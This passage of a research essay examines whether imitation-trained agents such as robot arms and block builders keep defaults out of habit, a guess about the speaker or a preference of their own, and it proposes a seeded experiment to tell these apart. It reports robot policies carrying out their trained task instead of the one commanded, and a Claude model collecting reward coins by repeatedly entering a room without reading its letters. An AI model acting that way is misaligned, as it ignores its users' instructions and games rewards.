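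OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often on one set of tasks when given a blank command as it did with the normal one. Models almost never succeeded when asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The arms still tended to carry out the original task.

This complicates the rewording test. If an agent keeps its default when a command is reworded, that is consistent with both a guess about the speaker and a preference of the agent's own, but a policy that ignores words altogether will pass the test most easily.

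Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured this more fully. They wrote 50 new tasks using LIBERO's scene layouts and recorded how often three models did the new task and how often they did the task they had learned in that scene.

| Model | Usual command: success | No command: success | New command: did the new task | New command: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
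| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Without a command, success was lowest on a set of ten tasks that share the same scene, with 10.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and 10.2% for π0.5. A model that always did the same one of the ten would succeed 10% of the time, but so would one that chose a task at random. These two models would have very different defaults, so researchers would need to record which task the arm actually did. (Fei and colleagues report instead that OpenVLA-OFT's success fell substantially only on the longest tasks, where Fang and colleagues measured 85.0%. Perhaps the two teams removed the command in different ways.)

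A blank command may also be a poor way to reveal a default. π0 did the old task 45.0% of the time when told to do something else, but succeeded only 18.5% of the time when given no command. Although the figures come from different sets of tasks, the gap suggests that blank commands disrupt π0, possibly because its training included nothing like them.

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test that replaced every instruction with a generic one, such as "do something". A version of π0 that used the paper's own steering method completed 62.5% of the original tasks. Its success rate was 5.4% on the set with a shared scene and 96.2% on the set with different objects. Given such a vague command, this model usually did the task it had learned in that scene. A vague command is probably better than an empty one for measuring a default.

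The training data are a likely reason these models neglect language. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of their datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. If a scene nearly always comes with the same command, the words add little to what the image already shows.

SIMA's agents probably depend much more on their commands. They learned from people who did many different things in the same places, and SIMA 1 easily outperformed its no-language version. The robot results are more relevant to a scene where players nearly always did the same thing, such as the kitchen with the knife and the carrot.

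### Why a familiar task can look like stubbornness

A person who picked up the soup when asked for the tomato sauce would seem stubborn, because we'd assume they had understood the request. A network that doesn't use the words at all would do the same thing, and so might one that uses the words but is influenced more by the scene.

As Fang and colleagues point out, Bayes' rule applies here much as it did for the cloned agents, so the command adjusts the odds set by the scene. Suppose that, judging by the scene alone, an arm is 50 times as likely to reach for the soup as for the sauce, and equally likely to reach for the sauce and for a carton of milk. The command "pick up the tomato sauce" then multiplies the sauce's probability weight by 20.

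| Situation | Soup | Sauce | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| "Pick up the tomato sauce" | 70% | 28% | 1% |
| Same command, soup removed | – | 95% | 5% |
| Same command, guidance at λ = 1 | 11% | 89% | 0.2% |

With the command, the weights are 50, 20 and 1, so the arm takes the soup in 50 out of 71 cases. It would appear to give up success to get the soup, but it distinguishes the sauce from the milk very well and disobeys only because the soup was so common in training.

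π0.5 behaves somewhat like this. In 50 trials without a command, most of its grasps were around the familiar object. After a command for a different object, they were spread around both, so the command had some effect. When Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from one set of scenes, π0.5 touched the right object in 68.5% of runs instead of 39.3%, and its success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

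The model could therefore do many of these tasks but often failed when the familiar object was there. But even an arm that ignored language would touch the right object more often with fewer objects to choose from, so this doesn't prove that the model was using the command. To check, researchers could name each of the remaining objects in turn and see whether the arm's choice changes to match.

Fang and colleagues also tried guidance, applying it to the predicted movements instead of the probabilities. They trained a separate network to predict movements without a command. With guidance, π0.5 did the old task in 36.2% of runs, down from 60.9%, but its success at the new task rose only from 13.2% to 21.7%.

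In at least two runs out of five, the arm now completed neither task, so some of the original failures must have come from a lack of skill. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it failed when a single command asked for both. As with FILM and the red mug, such a failure isn't a sacrifice.

Moving the favoured object is also a useful test. When Zhou and colleagues took the salad dressing away, the arm reached for the place where the dressing usually stood and grasped at nothing. When they moved objects by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while π0.5 coped with shifts of up to about 0.4. An arm that pursued the dressing would have followed it to its new position. These arms persist despite their commands, but they don't vary their means as the working definition requires,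 so their behaviour is closer to FILM's microwave routine.

### Putting a price on the default

Suppose a wall adds d steps to building in the near corner. If the corner is worth β to the builder and each extra step subtracts κ from that value, the builder should build there as long as κd is less than β, and switch to another corner at d = β/κ. The experimenter could also deduct points for using the corner and find the deduction at which the builder switches.

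Running the test with both steps and points makes it possible to check whether the builder's choices are consistent. If the builder gives up the corner at 30 steps in one test and at 6 points in the other, a point is worth five steps to it. It should then walk up to five extra steps to earn a point when no corner is involved. A fixed routine would probably fail this check.

Each explanation also predicts a different response to price:

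- **Habit:** the builder pays when the players in its recordings did, and may behave erratically at prices they never faced.
- **Speaker inference:** the response depends on who bears the cost. The builder should avoid a long detour if the architect is waiting, but may accept one that costs the architect nothing.
- **Own preference:** the builder pays up to a fairly steady limit, whatever form the cost takes.
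- **Accident:** the builder may not respond to the price at all, or may lose its leaning as soon as the wall hides the corner.

Any drawback used in a test has to matter to the agent. SIMA 1 fails some tests if it touches a distractor, but it learned from recordings without any reward or penalty, so the failure doesn't show how much it would give up to touch the object. An experimenter should first check that the agent avoids the drawback when it has nothing to gain by accepting it. If the drawback is a longer route, for example, the agent should take the shorter of two routes to the same place.

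No published study appears to have tested how much an agent that plays from screen images will give up to keep its default. In the closest study, Tagliabue and Dung adapted a method for measuring how strongly animals want things and used it to test three Anthropic language models: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The researchers first gave each model three open requests, such as "Please feel free to talk about anything you want", 100 times each, and picked out the most common themes in its answers. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often wrote about consciousness, while Sonnet 3.7 more often wrote about AI and creativity.

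Each model then previewed four virtual rooms connected by a hallway and explored them, deciding when to move, read a letter or wait. Each room held 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters about the model's favourite themes, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. The researchers shuffled the rooms between sessions, so that a habit of going to Room 1 wouldn't look like an interest in a topic.

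In the free condition, the model could explore at no charge. In the cost condition, the model received 200 coins to spend. After it had read four letters, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins, the criticism room 2, and the others 10 each. In the reward condition, the model instead earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room, 20 for the criticism room, and 10 for each of the others. Each model had ten sessions in each condition.

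| Model | Room | Letters read, free | Letters read, with costs | Letters read, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Favourite | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4 | Criticism | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | Favourite | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 4 | Criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Favourite | about 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Criticism | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Opus 4 read the most letters in its favourite room in all three conditions, though only by a small margin when the criticism room paid ten times as much. Sonnet 4 favoured its preferred themes even more strongly when exploring freely, but read more criticism once that earned coins. So a strong default in the free condition didn't mean that a model would keep to it when another room earned more coins. Sonnet 3.7 had no clear favourite even when exploring freely.

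However, the prices were lower than they seem. The models paid to enter a room and could then read as many of its letters as they liked, so 20 of their 200 coins bought access to every letter in the favourite room. Sonnet 4 didn't understand this, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left.

The models also had no information about what the coins were for. If a model treats them as worthless, it gives up nothing by spending them. A model that collects them may be guessing that whoever offered the reward wants it to. Sonnet 3.7 kept going in and out of the criticism room even after it stopped reading letters, and collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

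With only ten sessions of each kind, chance can also affect the results a lot. Opus 4 started in its favourite room in nine of the ten free sessions but only six of the ten reward sessions. The rewards can't explain this difference, because Opus 4 learned about them only after reading four letters.

Finally, the models could visit their favourite room without failing at anything. The prompt described them as agents reading letters, and they could read letters anywhere. The experiment made following a default modestly disadvantageous, but it didn't test whether a model would give up success at an instructed task.

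Even with a better deterrent, an imitator could copy its demonstrators' willingness to put up with it. Suppose players walked round a wall to a favourite building site 80% of the time when the detour took ten steps, 50% of the time at thirty, and 10% at sixty. A builder cloned from their play would learn the same percentages. It would seem less willing to walk to the site as the detour grew, with a switching point at thirty steps, just because the players were.

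Language models could learn something similar from human writing, in which people pay extra for things they enjoy and resent being paid to endure insults. Opus 4 called it "a cruel irony" that the conversations it claimed to value most earned the fewest coins. That may reflect a preference, but a human character would probably say the same thing.

A copied preference could still be the agent's own, but testing what the agent will give up to keep its default can't distinguish a preference from a habit if the demonstrators faced similar trade-offs. A trade-off they never faced, such as giving up a tool that players normally can't trade, would be more informative. If the rates at which the builder gives up one thing for another stayed consistent there as well, they would be harder to explain as copying.

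### Moving a goal inside the network

Because an imitator can behave as if it had a preference, researchers have also looked for goals inside networks. The clearest result comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

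The agent took no commands, but its training had left open which of two goals it should pursue, much as a vague command does. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between them at a fork. Using three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, they could predict its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

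The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall could attract the agent even if the path to it was long. A builder that favours the nearest corner might similarly be responding to the corner's straight-line distance rather than the number of steps to reach it.

About halfway through the network, its activity is a set of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these 11 grids, Mini and colleagues ran it on one maze while replacing them with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

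The researchers then set a single number in one grid to a high value, leaving the other 32,767 numbers unchanged. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right-hand corner. Moving the cheese itself was more effective than any of the edits, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in other ways.

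This is good evidence that the network represents a target and uses it to choose a route. If it had only memorised sequences of moves, changing one number would be unlikely to send it to a new place by a suitable path. The result supports the varied-means part of the working definition.

But the grids tracked the cheese, not the corner the agent went to by default. Mini and colleagues didn't find a representation of the corner, and there may not be one. The agent could generally tend to go up and to the right, which would lead it to the corner without the network representing the corner as a target.

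A goal that researchers can edit isn't necessarily a preference. Changing the word "mug" to "cup" in FILM's plan would send the agent to a cup, but FILM doesn't prefer mugs. The word came from its command, and a different command would replace it. To support the preference view, researchers would need to find a representation of the near corner that stays active when the command asks for the far one. Weakening that representation should then make the builder more likely to follow the command.

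The other views also predict what such a search might find. If the default is a guess about the speaker, the network should represent what the speaker wants, and editing that representation should change where the tower goes. If the default is an accident, it may depend on a feature such as one colour channel, as it did for many of the agents that looked for a yellow line. If the default is a habit, the network might link scenes directly to moves, or it might represent a target that players usually chose. A network that represents such a target could look much like that of an agent with a preference.

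### Looking inside agents that take commands

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that earlier papers on robot policies showed where a network's attention fell or which actions it considered, but didn't analyse its internal representations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) went further by matching parts of a network's activity with the words closest to them in meaning. They found groups related to speed and direction, and strengthening these while the model was running changed how the robot moved.

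This could help explain defaults about manner, such as whether an agent walks or runs to the campfire. It is less useful for explaining why a builder chooses one corner, because a direction of movement doesn't specify a destination.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) deals more directly with the arm that takes the soup. It examines π0.5 and another robot model, GR00T N1.7, using *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one run into another, as Mini and colleagues did with their mazes. It focuses on how changing the instruction affects the part of each network that produces movements. According to the paper, nobody had studied this systematically before.

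The method could help separate two cases that look the same from outside. Suppose a researcher gives the arm the same scene twice, commanding it to take the soup once and the sauce once, and it takes the soup both times. If the activity in the movement-producing part is the same in both runs, the difference between the commands never reached that part, just as the word "red" never reached FILM's choice of mug. If the activity differs, the information reached it but something else outweighed it. Whether the arm favours the soup is worth asking only in the second case, and even then the cause could be a strong habit.

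The same paper mentions a study of five vision-language-action models, which combine images, words and readings of the robot's own position. Averaging the models' activity across these inputs destroyed information that the actions depended on, although the researchers could still reconstruct the averages accurately. An analysis of such averages might therefore look reliable but miss whatever made the arm take the soup.

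## An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiment proposed below changes the training data, the speaker and the drawbacks of the default in the same agent, which no experiment described so far does. Its numbers are invented unless they come from a named source.

In the experiment, a builder stands on a square board with a pile of red blocks and a pile of blue ones, and a speaker tells it to "build a tower of three blocks". Colour works better than corners for this test because an experimenter can swap red and blue in a recording without changing the player's movements. The builder has to walk to a pile to fetch blocks, so moving a pile changes how much effort it takes to use that colour.

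### Sixty builders and three mixes

Each builder learns by behavioural cloning from recordings of a scripted player. When the command doesn't specify a colour, the script picks one at random, with odds that depend on the mix.

| Mix | Colour left open: red / blue | Colour named: red / blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 600 / 400 | 400 / 600 |
| Balanced | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| Blue | 400 / 600 | 600 / 400 |

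The recordings with a named colour even out the totals, so every builder sees 1,000 towers of each colour. Otherwise, builders trained on the red mix would get more practice with red. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, prove that ordinary cloning favours the most common behaviours in the data. A builder with less practice on blue towers might therefore seem to dislike them when it was just bad at building them.

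The script also follows three rules that matter later:

- It goes to the nearer of two piles of the same colour, but distance never affects which colour it picks.
- If a speaker has shown a liking for a particular corner, it builds there. No speaker in the recordings shows a liking for a colour.
- In 250 further recordings it responds to an open command by asking for the colour, and the answers are half red and half blue. It therefore asks after 20% of open commands.

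The experiment could build on the conversation generator in *BAP v2*, since it can already leave out a block's colour and add the question "What color?"

The experimenter trains 20 builders on each mix, using the same 20 seeds for every mix. Each builder then has a counterpart in every other mix with the same starting weights and order of recordings. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate random numbers for the agent and its environment, because if both share one seed, a change to either can alter every later random draw.

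### Five tests

The table gives the predictions for builders from the red mix. A dot (●) marks a prediction that at least one other explanation shares.

| Test | Habit | Speaker inference | Own preference | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open command | More red than in the other mixes ● | More red than in the other mixes ● | More red than in the other mixes, if the builder learned the preference ● | No consistent difference between mixes |
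| Open command, after the speaker has shown a liking for blue | No change ● | Blue | No change ● | No change ● |
| "Build a tower of three blue blocks" | Blue ● | Blue ● | Sometimes red | Blue ● |
| Open command, red pile farther away | No change | A switch to blue, sooner if the speaker is waiting | Red up to a steady limit | A switch to blue once red is harder to see |
| Open command, with the option to ask | A question 20% of the time ● | A question if the speaker's taste is unclear | Few questions, and a red tower | A question 20% of the time ● |

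The builder can't ask questions in the first four tests, but it should still do something definite after the open command. For example, a robot policy in *InstructMove* (2026) often grasped something even when its instruction said only "object".

An agent that builds a few red towers when asked for blue ones doesn't necessarily prefer red, because robot arms trained by imitation also disobey instructions when a familiar scene influences them more than the words do. If the agent does prefer red, it should also walk farther to get red blocks and avoid asking questions that might lead to a blue tower.

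To show a liking for blue, the speaker could swap the red blocks in two earlier towers for blue ones. But the builder might then use blue just because it came last. A second speaker, who has shown no such liking, should therefore also give the open command. A builder that draws conclusions about speakers should use blue mainly for the speaker who likes it, while one that repeats the last colour should use it for both.

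A builder can also fail this test because it is bad at working out what people like. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested household agents on 290 preferences. The strongest models planned some types of task almost without error when told the preference, but did much worse when they had to infer it from a few demonstrations. The experiment should therefore include a version in which the speaker says, "I like my towers blue."

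### The closest published experiment

Nobody appears to have published the whole design. The closest experiment is Build What I Mean, a block-building test from *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026). It covers the speaker and the questions but doesn't vary the training data.

In this test, a language model builds structures for two speakers, who each leave out a colour or a number in 12 of 20 instructions. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when it matches the structure just built. Literal Lisa's missing details match it in only 4 of the 12 cases. The model gains 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one, and loses 5 for asking a question.

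A wrong guess therefore leaves the builder 20 points worse off than a right one. Whitten, Chen and Baddam (2026) work out in *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* that, under the ask-or-act rule, asking is better than guessing when the guess is less than 75% likely to be right, provided answers are reliable. Once the builder knows the speakers, it should ask Pia no questions and Lisa 12.

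None of the three models did this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked each speaker about 12, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5 on average. In a separate experiment without questions, GPT-5.1 rated its confidence 0.6 points lower on a four-point scale for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's. The difference between the speakers apparently affected its confidence but not its decisions about whether to ask. Newer models may do better, but an experimenter should count questions instead of relying on confidence ratings.

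The proposed test could use the same scoring. The builder should ask which color to use if 60% of speakers want red, but not if a speaker's known preference makes blue 90% likely. A cloned builder can't know the scoring, but if it infers what speakers want, it should still ask less often after the speaker has shown a preference.

### Why the seed is the unit of analysis

Suppose one builder from the red mix makes 130 red towers in 200 episodes. If the episodes are independent, this result is more likely under a 60% rate than under a 50% rate by a factor of

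(0.6 / 0.5)^130 × (0.4 / 0.5)^70 ≈ 3,200

That is strong evidence that this builder favours red, but not that the red mix caused it. A builder trained on the balanced mix could favour red just as much because of its seed, and another thousand towers from this builder wouldn't rule that out.

Treating those towers as a thousand separate tests of the mix would be *pseudoreplication*, counting related observations as if they were independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends reducing each independent run to one number and comparing those numbers. Here, that number is each builder's share of red towers.

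Robots can vary with the random seed much as the maze agents did. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four copies of a robot model trained on the same 50 demonstrations scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10.

Suppose that seeds spread the builders' true rates around the average for their mix with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Chance in 200 episodes adds about 3.5 points, for a total of √(10² + 3.5²) ≈ 10.6. The builder with 65% red towers is 5 points from the 60% we expect for the red mix and 15 points from the 50% we expect for the balanced one. If the rates follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio for the mix is only

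exp[(15² − 5²) / (2 × 10.6²)] ≈ 2.4

If the same builder stayed at 65% over unlimited episodes, the ratio would rise only to 2.7. With twenty builders averaging 60% red, it would be about 7,000.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separates these sources of chance for agents in a small grid world. In a simplified form, the variance of the average over n builders with m episodes each is

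σ²_seed / n + σ²_episode / (nm)

Adding episodes without adding builders shrinks only the second term. With the numbers above, 200 episodes from one builder give a standard error of 10.6 points, while 200 episodes split evenly among 20 builders give 4.2.

The same approach shows whether 20 seeds are enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between two mixes at the usual 5% level, the experimenter needs about 7.85 V / δ² seeds, where V is the variance of the difference between paired builders. A pilot with a few builders would give a first estimate of V. If pairing doesn't reduce the variance, V is 2 × 10.6² ≈ 225. Detecting the 10-point difference between the red and balanced mixes then takes 18 seeds, and detecting the 20-point difference between red and blue takes five. If the standard deviation due to seeds is 20 points instead of 10, detecting the 10-point difference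 takes 65 seeds. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain such calculations in *How Many Random Seeds?*

Reducing each builder to a verdict such as "prefers red" would be a mistake. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, about ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success, but a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would have needed about a hundred.

To compare the red and blue mixes, the experimenter subtracts each blue-mix builder's share of red towers from its red-mix counterpart's share. If the mix had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. If all 20 differences are positive, only two of the 2^20 (about a million) possible sign patterns are as extreme: all positive and all negative. The probability of such a result by chance is therefore about 0.000002.

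The spread between builders also matters, because an average of 50% in the balanced mix could come from 20 builders that each use both colours equally, or from ten that nearly always use red and ten that nearly always use blue. The second outcome would be strong evidence for accident.

### How far will the builder walk for red?

To estimate what red is worth to a builder, the experimenter varies the extra distance to the red pile and fits a curve to that builder's choices:

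log [P(red) / P(blue)] = a − bd + cs

Here d is the number of extra steps to the red pile, and s is 1 if that pile is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The last term separates a habit of going left from a preference for red. With the side averaged out, the builder is indifferent when a − bd = 0, so d = a / b.

Suppose a builder uses red 60% of the time at equal distances, 50% with ten extra steps and 40% with twenty. Then a is 0.405 and b is 0.0405, so the builder is indifferent at ten extra steps. The scripted player ignored distance when picking a colour, so a builder that only copies that player should use red 60% of the time at every distance. The experimenter should check b first, because this builder's b would be close to zero and a / b would be meaningless.

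If a builder uses red at every distance, the fitted value of *a* grows without limit. Wang and colleagues had this problem with language models that always chose the shorter task or always chose the longer one. They kept the curve finite by adding a few artificial, evenly split choices at both ends of the range. This stabilizes the fit but can't show at what distance the builder would stop using red. If the longest distance tested was 40 steps, the result should be reported as "more than 40 steps".

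Suppose the builder will walk at most ten steps to the red pile. Two variations help explain this limit. In the first, the speaker is in a hurry. If the limit drops to three steps, the builder is probably taking the speaker into account. In the second, a low fence lengthens the walk to the red pile without changing how the pile looks from the starting point. If the builder still uses red as often, distance probably mattered only because it made red harder to see. If the limit stays near ten steps in both variations, the result would best fit a preference of the builder's own.

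To confirm that the builder minds walking at all, the experimenter can check that it goes to the nearer of two red piles when there is no blue one.

### What could give a misleading result

One colour may be easier to see than the other. Suppose it is red, and that this adds 0.35 to the log-odds of choosing red in every mix. Builders trained on the red, balanced and blue mixes would use red in about 68%, 59% and 49% of towers. An experimenter who trained only on the blue mix would find almost no default and might conclude that the data don't matter. Comparing all three mixes would reveal both the effect of the data and the constant lean towards red. The background also matters. Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced textured backgrounds with black and found that their agents' choices involving red and green lines became much more alike.

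Human players would have their own colour preferences, so if an experimenter made the red mix by keeping more recordings of red towers, the mix would also contain more play by people who like red. Those people might also build faster or stand in different places. Recolouring the blocks in the same recordings avoids this problem, as does using the scripted player.

The type of policy can also distort the frequencies. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains why some cloned policies fail to keep all the behaviours in their demonstrations. A builder with this fault might use only red after seeing it 60% of the time, without having any preference for it. If a builder also loses a colour with the balanced mix, it probably has this fault. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) reports a similar check for a policy without language,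 comparing which of two blocks it reached first with what the demonstrators did. The policy kept both behaviours but didn't always match their frequencies.

If the builder is based on a language model, it may lean towards a colour because of pretraining text that only the developer can inspect. The experimenter should measure the model's choices before any training on towers. If the model receives the board as text, replacing "red" and "blue" with invented words would show whether the lean depends on the colour names. Twenty seeds also provide weaker evidence here because they vary only the later training. All 20 builders share the same pretrained model, so a lean they have in common could still be an accident of that model's training.

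Classifier-free guidance would exaggerate the default in this design. Red makes up 60% of towers after an open command but 50% of all towers, so the open command raises the odds of red from 1 to 1.5. At guidance strength λ, the odds become 1.5^(1+λ). The builder would use red 69% of the time at λ = 1 and 92% at λ = 5, which could look like a strong preference. The main results should therefore come from λ = 0.

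### Who could run it

An outsider could run a small version of the whole experiment. Reveron-Fonseca trained and tested 60 simple grid-world agents on one laptop in about six and a half hours. Those agents used reinforcement learning and didn't follow commands, so the builders would probably take longer.

Outsiders can also use larger open models. Chaturvedi and colleagues have released Nebula and their artificial building instructions, so anyone can test Nebula with the open command, a speaker's liking and a named colour. Nebula writes block positions without walking to a pile, so the distance test would need a different agent. Bila and colleagues have published the code for Build What I Mean, which includes the option to ask. Outsiders could fine-tune the open Llama model behind Nebula on the three mixes, but they couldn't control its earlier training text.

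Someone with access to the finished SIMA 2 agent could run all five tests in a suitable game to see whether its default changes with the speaker, a clear command or a longer walk. To find out whether the default came from the recordings or the seed, DeepMind would have to retrain the agent several times on altered data. Repeating only the last stage of training would take less effort, but every copy would then have the same leanings from earlier stages.
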